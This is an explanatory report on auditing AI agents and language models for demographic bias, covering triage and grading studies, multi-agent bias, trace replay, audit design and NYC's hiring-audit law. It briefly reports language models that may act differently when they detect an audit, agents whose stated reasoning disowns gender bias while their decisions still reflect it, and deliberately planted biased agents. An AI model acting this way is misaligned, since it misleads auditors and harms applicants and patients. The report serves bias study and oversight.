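Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied models that grade human call-centre agents. The model reads a transcript, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", and writes coaching notes. Employers may use the results to decide on pay and promotion.

The researchers changed 3,000 real transcripts in 13 ways that should not affect the grade, then compared the answers of 18 models. On average, between 5.4% and 13.0% of answers flipped, depending on the model. Chance alone doesn't explain this. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate, at 5.4%, but when it received an identical transcript again, only 1.3% of its answers changed.

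| Change to the transcript or its heading | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Name and pronouns suggest a different gender | 6.8% |
| Name suggests a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name and phrases suggest a different ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Worker is more or less polite | 6.9% |
| Worker is more or less formal | 7.1% |
| Heading includes notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Changing the worker's gender flipped about as many answers as changing how often the worker said "please", so the models may be reacting to any change in the text rather than to gender in particular. Repeated runs of the same prompt are too lenient a baseline to rule this out. A better baseline would replace the name with another from the same group.

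The coaching notes had the largest effect. Notes from a customer's earlier contacts could similarly sway the lender's agent if it reads them. Groups that have received harsher notes in the past would then be at a disadvantage even if the agent ignored names.

### Men and women in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on short case descriptions based on records from a Boston emergency department. They added invented first names and made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's name and gender. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

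The table shows how often the two ratings in a pair differed, and how many times the woman got the less urgent rating for each time the man did. The net effect, calculated from those two figures, is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating minus the share in which the man did. The last column shows the results after the researchers removed the name, age and gender.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman less urgent / man less urgent | Net effect | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
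|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every flip rate exceeds the 5% they allowed for chance. But they measured chance variation in only one model, Gemini, where 2 of 499 ratings changed on a repeat run. The last column suggests that 5% was too low for some of the others. The two descriptions in a pair should be identical without a name, age or gender, so any remaining flips would be run-to-run variation. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, that variation is about as large as the flip rate with gender included, or larger.

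The direction of the flips is much better evidence of bias. Noise should favour men and women equally, and DeepSeek's flips did split evenly, with a ratio of exactly 1.00, when the identifying details were removed. With those details included, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it gave the woman the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in only 10. Nemotron's flip rate was almost four times as high as DeepSeek's, but its net effect was less than half as large and slightly favoured women. Ranking the models by flip rate would therefore have missed the one with the strongest bias.

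Replacing only the name with another from the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings. Changing both name and gender changed a similar share, 12.0%.

Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed effects. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, while DeepSeek's barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Without replicates under the new instruction, it is unclear whether that model became more sensitive to gender or just more erratic.

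These are also single ratings based on a written description, whereas a triage nurse would see the patient. But the descriptions come from real records, and there are enough pairs to detect a net effect of a few percentage points, which AgentFairBench could not do with its 12 triage profiles.

### A test of the lender's agent

The lender can go further than these studies by letting its agent run the whole process in a copy of its systems. Morla and colleagues calculate that 36 matched sets with three replicates would detect a penalty of half a standard deviation against one group 97% of the time. With six groups, the test would take 648 runs (36 sets × 6 groups × 3 replicates). Staff should choose mostly borderline applications, because the agent will approve or refuse clear cases whatever the applicant's name.

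Every document has to carry the new name. If staff change only the application form, the payslips and bank statements won't match it, and the agent will rightly refer the altered versions to a loan officer. The copies of outside services, such as the credit bureau, also have to recognise all six names, or the test will measure failed identity checks.

Each of the three runs could use a different name from the same group. The variation between runs would then include the effect of changing names within a group as well as chance, which gives a more realistic noise floor than repeating the same name. The lender would apply the shuffling test to approvals, interest rates, document requests, delays and referrals. Because it is testing five outcomes, it should correct for multiple comparisons and confirm any apparent gap with new applications.

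## Tracing a disparity to a step or an agent

Suppose that in a name-swap test, the lender's agent approves 60% of applications with names from group A and 52% of the same applications with names from group B. To close the 8-point gap, the lender needs to know where it arises.

### How one gap can have different causes

A tool might cause the disparity, such as a credit-bureau search that often fails to match the spelling of names in group B. The agent might use its tools in a different order, asking group B for extra documents before it requests a score. Or it might gather the same evidence for both groups but judge group B more harshly in the final summary. Any of these could produce the same difference in approvals.

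Gaps at separate steps can also cancel out. If the search tool lowers group B's approval rate by 5 percentage points and a lenient summary raises it by 5, the final test shows no gap. If the lender later makes its summaries stricter, a gap will appear.

Steps that each look fair can produce an unfair result together. Suppose 80% of each group passes an identity check and 80% of each group passes an income check. In group A the same people fail both checks, so 80% pass both. In group B no one fails both checks, so only 60% pass both. Each check has an impact ratio of 1.00, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.75.

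Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair parts can form an unfair system. In one example, advertisers compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose a job advertiser bids 50% of the time when a woman visits the page and 50% of the time when an equally qualified man does. A grocery advertiser, which wins whenever both bid, bids 60% of the time for the woman and 20% of the time for the man, because she buys more groceries. The woman then sees the job advert 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and the man sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Parts that look unfair can also combine into a fair system, so testing each part alone does not show whether the whole system is fair.

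### Measuring gaps at each step

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) audited each step of MedRAX, a medical agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model called the driver chooses among six kinds of tools, such as a classifier and a segmenter (which outlines parts of the image), and then writes an answer. The researchers tested five drivers on two datasets, of 2,500 and 2,000 questions. They compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older ones.

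Besides the usual gaps in final answers, they defined three measures:

tool gap = group 1's accuracy when the agent used the tool − group 2's accuracy when it used the tool

transition gap = P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group 1) − P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group 2)

reasoning gap = highest group average of a feature of the final response − lowest group average

The reasoning gap includes a judge model's score for reasoning quality, the number of hedging words such as "possibly", and the number of words that mention age or gender. The lender would see a transition gap if the agent went straight from the payslip reader to the credit score for 80% of men but 65% of women.

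The largest equalized-odds gap in the final answers was 20.79 percentage points, between age groups, when the agent ran on Qwen3-VL. When the agent used the segmenter, accuracy differed between groups by up to 50 percentage points. The order in which the agent used its tools also varied between groups. In one dataset, it more often returned to the classifier after using an image viewer when the patient was a man.

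### How much of the gap is noise

Xu and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and give a 95% interval of 8.91 to 33.72 points for the equalized-odds gap. The gap is an absolute value, so every resample gives zero or more, and the interval will almost always lie above zero even if the groups are equal. An interval above zero is therefore not evidence of a real difference here, as it normally would be.

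*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) demonstrates the problem with 100 simulated groups for which a model is equally accurate. The true variance between groups was zero, but none of 1,000 ordinary 95% intervals included zero. Resampling worsens the problem because it adds more chance variation to what is already in the data.

A rough calculation shows what the DUCX results would be if age made no difference. It assumes two age groups of equal size, correct answers spread evenly over six options, and an equalized-odds measure that takes the largest gap among the options. It also assumes that the published figures are averages over the resamples. The table covers four drivers on the larger dataset.

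| Driver | Accuracy gap, reported | Accuracy gap, expected by chance | Equalized-odds gap, reported | Equalized-odds gap, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.1 | 2.1 | 20.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.4 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Apart from Qwen3-VL's equalized-odds gap, these figures are roughly what chance alone would produce. That gap may be real, but it is the largest of 20 results (five drivers × two attributes × two datasets), so it could also be due to chance. If the measure does compare answer options, it also has little clinical meaning, because it is arbitrary whether the right diagnosis is option B or option D.

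The 50-point tool gap is even harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't say how many cases it is based on. If the agent used the segmenter for only four men and four women, a difference of two answers between the groups would produce it.

The agent also decides when to use a tool, so the cases in which it uses one may differ between groups. Suppose the lender's agent correctly assesses 95% of simple files and 70% of complex ones in both groups. It runs a fraud check on 100 files from group A, of which 80 are simple, and on 100 from group B, of which 20 are simple. Its accuracy on these files is then 90% for group A and 75% for group B, a 15-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of simple and complex files.

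Transition gaps have the same weakness because the X-rays came from different patients, and men and women may have had different illnesses. Matched sets, described in the previous section, would avoid this. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical agents, also fixes the order of the agent's steps, so that changing the patient's description can't change that order. As a result, the audit can't detect unfairness in how an agent chooses its steps.

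The reasoning gaps are also fragile. Qwen3-VL's responses about men and women differed by an average of 5.3 hedging words, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 14.4. A few very long responses with many hedging words could produce this result.

### Bias that arises among several agents

Some systems have several agents discuss each case, and the group's decisions can be more biased than those of any member. Voting alone can cause this. Suppose three agents each approve 60% of group A and 55% of group B, their decisions on each applicant are independent, and the majority wins. The group then approves 64.8% of A and 57.5% of B, which widens the gap from 5 points to 7.3.

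*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested discussion among different language models, usually in groups of three. The models predicted whether 488 people earned more than $50,000 and whether 763 German bank customers were a high credit risk. In one format, agents responded to one another's answers from the start. In the other, each agent wrote a draft alone before seeing the others' drafts. Discussion lasted up to five rounds and usually ended when all the agents agreed.

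The researchers compared results for men and women on accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that were right), true and false positive rates, equalized odds and F1. The table shows accuracy gaps on the income task in percentage points.

| Members | Gap for each member alone | Gap for the group in each format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
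| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The top row is the paper's main example of bias that no member shows alone, although every member already had a gap of more than 10 points. The group's accuracy gap exceeded every member's in only three of the 37 group results, all on the income task and by at most 2.1 points. Its equalized-odds gap did so in only four, all on the credit task and by at most 2.2 points. If about a third of the 488 people were women, as in the full income dataset, 2.1 points amounts to three or four women. Madigan and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so chance could explain these differences.

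The paper also states that groups amplified bias up to tenfold, but this figure compares a group with its least biased member. Grok 4 had a precision gap of 2.3 points by itself, and a group that included it had a gap of 25.6. Claude Sonnet 4, another member of that group, had a gap of 27.7 points by itself. Discussion slightly reduced the accuracy gap more often than not, so this study doesn't show that discussion usually creates bias. The lender should still test the whole group, because the members' results don't predict the group's.

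*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) reports more consistent amplification. Each agent in a chain divided 100% of its preference among three people who differed in age, gender and race, and later agents favoured one person more strongly. The main measure, the Gini coefficient, measures how unequal the three shares are, regardless of who is favoured, so it would also rise if later agents more strongly favoured a woman half the time and a man the other half. The paper separately reports preferences for younger people, women and Black people.

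In a theoretical model from *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a slight initial preference can become the whole group's view once agents conform to one another strongly enough. Mixing different kinds of agents weakens the effect. In a simulated hiring panel in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent received biased instructions for two rounds, and the panel remained biased after the researchers removed the instructions. An operator who inspected only the final round might find no faulty agent.

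### Replaying a trace

An experiment can locate a cause more reliably than a comparison of logs. In trace replay, testers restore an agent to the point just before a chosen step, change one thing and let it carry on. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses this to find which step caused a failure, such as an unjustified refund. To study fairness, the lender can change the signal of group membership:

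1. **Restore the case.** Staff choose 200 borderline applications with names from group A. They restore the agent to the moment before a chosen step, such as deciding which documents to request.
2. **Change the name and continue.** In the test version, the agent takes that step with a name from group B. The software then puts the original name back, keeps whatever the agent did and lets it finish. In the control version, the original name stays throughout. Staff run each version ten times per application.
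3. **Measure the difference.** Staff subtract the control's approval rate from the test version's. They repeat the procedure for the other steps, then for a complete run with the name changed throughout.

The results below are invented. For simplicity, every control has an approval rate of 60%.

| Where the name changes | Approval rate | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | 59% | −1 point |
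| Choosing what to request | 55% | −5 points |
| Writing the final summary | 60% | 0 |
| Every step | 52% | −8 points |

Most of the gap seems to arise when the agent chooses what to request. It might ask group B for an extra payslip and then refuse people who don't send one. The separate effects add up to 6 points rather than 8. Each difference has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 2-point shortfall could be chance, but the steps could also reinforce each other.

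The control allows for run-to-run variation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a similar control to test whether models could repair failed office tasks. They first replayed 143 runs five times each without correcting anything, and the results of 40 were too unstable to use.

Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it. Shah points out that an irrelevant early step can therefore seem to matter, because the decisive later step is rerun too and may come out differently. He takes the cause to be the last step at which a rerun still changes the outcome. In the lender's test, the control reruns the same later steps, so this effect cancels out on average.

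Responsibility is harder to assign when steps act together. Suppose the agent refuses an applicant only if it requests an extra payslip and then mentions the missing payslip in its summary. Preventing either action prevents the refusal, so each step looks fully responsible. The Shapley value divides the responsibility by averaging each step's effect over every order in which testers could add the steps. Here each step would get half. In an artificial example with a known answer, Shah's software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant one.

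### Planting bias in one agent

In a system with several agents, testers can replace one agent's message instead of a name. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of five identical agents that predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission for 1,000 people per task. The researchers replaced one agent's answer with "true" for every man or "false" for every woman, added a sexist justification, and let the other agents continue. They compared the results with matching runs without the replacement, and measured how much untouched runs varied.

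The effect of planting bias in an agent depended heavily on the agent's position. In one arrangement, a central agent exchanged answers with four outer agents and made the final decision. With the model Qwen3-8B, planting bias in the central agent changed about a quarter of later decisions, while planting it in one to three outer agents changed almost none. When the agents worked in a chain, the equal-opportunity gap in Qwen3-8B's final decisions rose by up to 70 points.

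As with the flip rates in the previous section, many decisions could change with little change in the equal-opportunity gap. With Gemma 4 12B, a biased answer from the fourth agent in a chain reversed up to 20% of final decisions but barely affected the gap.

Reading the agents' explanations wouldn't have been enough to trace the bias. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions, dismissing evidence about a woman's income that they had previously accepted. The planted bias was blatant, so the study shows how bias can spread but not how often it arises in practice.

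### What replay costs

Replay needs a more complete trace than an ordinary investigation, including the full text of the agent's input at each step. It also needs the same model, because if the supplier has since updated it, the lender will be testing the new model on the old model's work. Even an unchanged model's actions vary between runs, so Shah recommends reporting how often a replay matches the original actions.

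The tools must be safe to run again, because a replay connected to the real payment system could pay out a second loan. Shah used imitation tools and excluded real tools with lasting effects from the method's scope. Canale and Soulis built a simulated online shop. Before each test, their software repeated every recorded action and checked that the result was identical.

A lender could do the changed run on a copy of its own systems, but the run may need information that nobody recorded. If the agent asks for a payslip that the real applicant never had to send, staff have to decide whether the imaginary applicant sends it, how quickly, and what it shows. The measured gap will depend partly on those choices.

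Replicates account for much of the expense. The example above takes 16,000 full or partial runs (four comparisons × two versions × 200 applications × ten replays). At 10 cents each, these runs would cost $1,600. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many runs. Software might reduce the cost by predicting which steps are worth replaying. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), a model's top five choices included 93% of the high-effect steps in unfamiliar kinds of trace. But a step that strongly affects the result may not affect groups differently.

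### Replaying a sample of live cases

The lender could still use replay for monitoring if it started with a simple comparison. Each working day, software could choose 25 recent borderline applications at random and run each twice in a copy of the lender's systems, once under a name from each group. These runs would not affect the real decisions. The results could go into the betting test described earlier. With approval rates of 60% and 52%, and independent decisions within each pair, the test would need about 460 pairs, or just under four weeks of runs, even with the best fixed stake. Staff would start the more resource-intensive step-by-step replays only after an alarm.

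Like other name-swap tests, this would miss the effects of career gaps and of anything else in the file that differs between groups.

No one seems to have published a report of using trace replay to monitor fairness on live cases. Shah tested his method on artificial examples, Canale and Soulis used a simulated business, and Chataigner and colleagues used standard research datasets. The lender would therefore have to validate the method itself. It could, for instance, instruct a copy of its agent to request extra documents from one group, then check whether replay identifies that step.

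## Audits: access, evidence and legal duties

If the lender's own staff run the replays, they may prefer a reassuring result. An outside auditor has less at stake but usually has less access to the system. The auditor's choices at each stage, and what the lender lets the auditor see, determine what an audit can establish.

### From criterion to remedy

An accounting firm auditing the lender's agent must first choose a fairness criterion, and this choice can decide the result. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained a model on income data to satisfy demographic parity. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but among people who earned more than $50,000, the gap was 32 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model would pass an audit of demographic parity but fail one of equal opportunity.

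Audit criteria can cover more than statistics. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for New York City's hiring law that cover governance, risk assessment and differences in results between groups. Under criteria like these, a company with similar results across groups could still fail because nobody there is responsible for acting if disparities appear.

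Next, the auditor defines the population, the people and decisions the audit covers. Suppose the agent approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B outright, and loan officers then approve enough of the remaining applicants to bring both groups to 50%. The impact ratio is 0.75 for the agent and 1.00 for the whole process. New York's rules don't specify which ratio an auditor should measure, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

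After agreeing on access, the auditor should draw a random sample from all of the month's applications. If the lender chooses 200 files itself, the results apply only to those files.

The auditor should choose the test and the tolerance before seeing any results. Stopping early saves queries but can leave the audit inconclusive. In one of Pitsiorlas and colleagues' comparisons, their sequential test correctly found a violation in 15 of 20 runs and reached no conclusion in the other five. A test that always used 4,000 queries was right in all 20.

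The audit report should give the number of people in each group, the result for each group, the amount of missing data, the version of the system and the limits on the auditor's access. In the last stage, the remedy, someone has to correct the fault by a set date and the auditor has to repeat the test, because otherwise auditors can document the same gap every year.

### What each kind of access can show

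| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions or replies only | The size of the gap on the auditor's own test cases | The cause, and whether real customers get the same answers |
| Scores | How far each group is from the cut-off | What later steps do with the scores |
| Logs of real cases | What happened to applicants, including delays and skipped checks | What would have happened under another name, and whether the logs are complete |
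| Inside access, with a copy of the system to test | Which step causes a gap, and whether the tested version is the one in use | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

Scores can reveal a weakness that is not visible in the decisions alone. If the agent approves applications at 70 points, two groups may have the same approval rate even though most approved applicants in one group score 71 and most in the other score 85. Raising the cut-off to 72 would then create a large gap between the two approval rates.

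The lender may be unable to grant inside access because it rents its language model. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, reports that employers there have the same difficulty, since neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the supplier's software and training data. The lender should therefore secure audit rights when it signs its contract with the model's supplier.

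### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query or stay within a supplier's limits. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries by selecting the most informative ones. They measured AUC, which for a hate-speech filter is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

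The auditor wants to know how much AUC differs between two groups, and starts with a pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are already known. The method, called BAFA, works as follows:

1. Query the system on a small batch of texts and record the scores.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores approximately. Make the group gap as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other.
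3. Treat these two gaps as upper and lower limits on the true gap, and stop if they are close enough together.
4. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and repeat.

The table shows how many queries it took for the error in the estimated gap, averaged over 20 runs, to fall below a target. Stratified sampling draws texts at random within each group.

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
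|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The first row probably overstates the usual saving. The researchers deliberately gave that classifier a large gap of about 0.14, and the 95% interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. GPT-4.1-mini's gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an average error of 0.02 is too large to distinguish the smallest gap from zero. BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries to that model.

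BAFA saves queries but needs a lot of computing power because it keeps retraining the small models. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. The limits also aren't guaranteed to contain the true gap when the small models differ greatly from the audited one. If the lender gives its auditor unlimited free queries to the scoring model, random sampling is simpler.

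Hartmann and colleagues recommend reporting the remaining uncertainty as an interval instead of only a pass or fail. A regulator could then declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit.

### Systems that behave better under audit

An audit by query assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A company that recognises the auditor's queries could give more favourable answers, and it may need to change very few. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) analyses a platform that turns some refusals in the disadvantaged group into approvals, but only for the auditor:

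rate shown to the auditor = true rate × (1 − γ) + γ

Here γ is the share of refusals that the platform changes. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, as in the earlier example. To show the auditor an impact ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.76, it would have to make group B's approval rate appear to be 40%. That requires a γ of 0.02/0.62, or about 3%. Among 1,000 applicants from group B, only 20 answers would be false.

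The auditor can detect this by comparing the answers with a second source, such as decision letters sent to customers. If 2% of the answers for group B are false and the auditor checks 100 of them at random, the auditor has an 87% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.98^100). For the lender's agent, a mismatch could also come from ordinary run-to-run variation, so the auditor would also need repeated runs of the same case.

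Without a second source, an auditor can rely on knowledge of similar systems. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) treats a set of answers as suspicious if it looks fair but falls outside what the auditor would expect from an honest model. A dishonest platform would respond by changing as few answers as possible, and it could meet the auditor's expectations more easily if they were vague.

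Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models can often detect an obvious name-swap test, so they may behave differently under audit even if nobody intends to cheat. An auditor should therefore use realistic files, submit them at ordinary times and mix them with normal traffic.

### What New York's Local Law 144 requires

Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of some software used in hiring and promotion. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance*. Local Law 144 covers tools that score, classify, rank or recommend candidates, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

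DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year and calculated selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data
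- the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown
- the date on which it began using the tool

The employer must notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The law sets no maximum gap and doesn't require the employer to correct any gap. It also doesn't cover age or disability.

The rule's example shows how unstable the ratios can be. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they could omit the ratio for this group.

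If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), whose authors worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, argues that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, if half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and they are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

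An AI agent that rejects or ranks candidates could fall under the law, as older software does. A written summary of a résumé is harder to classify. It may strongly influence a recruiter, but it isn't clearly a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and the required calculations don't account for it.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding every audit that employers, suppliers and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

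At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all ratios were above 0.8 (96% of them, according to Gerchick and colleagues), because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. Some of the low ratios come from very small groups.

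Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer or supplier didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and 45% of the group with the highest selection rate. The published ratio of the two rates would be 0.89. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% (40/150, if none of the 50 were selected) to 60% (90/150, if all were), and the ratio could be from 0.59 to 1.33.

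Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that had the necessary information. The lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

Readers often can't tell whether an audit describes the employer that published it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool but may set different cut-offs. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had generated the scores at random, so the audit provides no evidence about how the tool treats people.

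### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives figures from the same study for only the 267 employers that had open jobs covered by the law. Of these, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some documents.

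These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might send its notices by email, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Two employers using identical software can have different duties, because the law applies only if the output carries enough weight in the decision. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

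Critics blame this discretion and the incentives. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might supply evidence for it. Some employers may have stopped using the tools in response, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

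### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had identified one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

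DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted and candidates may not know that an employer used a tool. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells the bias audits the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

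The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints better, check annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for violations proactively or fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

DCWP has since become more active in general. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner with more money and staff. It is unclear whether that will extend to hiring software.

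### Legal duties elsewhere

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that AI regulation and prominent audits concentrate on specified uses such as hiring, which leaves everyday activities with less scrutiny. The lender's scoring model and agent therefore face more duties than its chat assistant. Legislators have repeatedly changed the dates below, so a company should confirm them in the official texts.

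Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as assessing an individual's creditworthiness.

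Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

Since October 2025, California regulations have applied existing employment discrimination law to automated systems that make decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep related records for four years. The regulations don't require an audit, but bias testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

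The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its intended medical use. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommended plans for monitoring performance after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

The Australian Government's AI technical standard for government agencies now has an addendum on AI agents. Agencies must continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. The suggested checks include the order of its actions, its use of tools and memory, and whether it stays within its permissions. Agencies must also test, before and during use, whether agents choose suitable tools, pass them accurate parameters and retrieve the right information from memory. The addendum's monitoring and evaluation statements don't mention differences between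 groups, although the general standard still applies.

| Rules | Generated text | Agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | Only if the system has a high-risk use | Yes, for a high-risk use such as assessing creditworthiness |
| Colorado, from 2027 | If it materially influences a covered decision | If they make or materially influence a covered decision |
| California | If it helps someone make an employment decision | Yes, in employment decisions |
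| FDA | If its intended use makes the software a medical device | On the same condition |
| Australia | Yes, through the general standard | Yes, explicitly, but only for government agencies |

The first four sets of rules would mostly not apply to the lender's assistant if it only explained fees. If it began telling customers whether they were likely to qualify for a loan, the lender would have to reconsider whether those rules apply.

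### Can a supplier be liable?

Most of these duties fall on a particular company, and a company that rents software from a supplier may blame the supplier for any discrimination. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after employers that used it turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

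In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was legally the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the screening to its software. She saw no reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the supplier's liability as still being tested in October.

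The theory depends on what work an employer delegates, not on the technology used, so it could also cover a language model that screens candidates or an AI agent that rejects them. It is less likely to cover a model that only drafts job adverts. The case concerns employment law, so it wouldn't settle who is liable for a discriminatory loan decision.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

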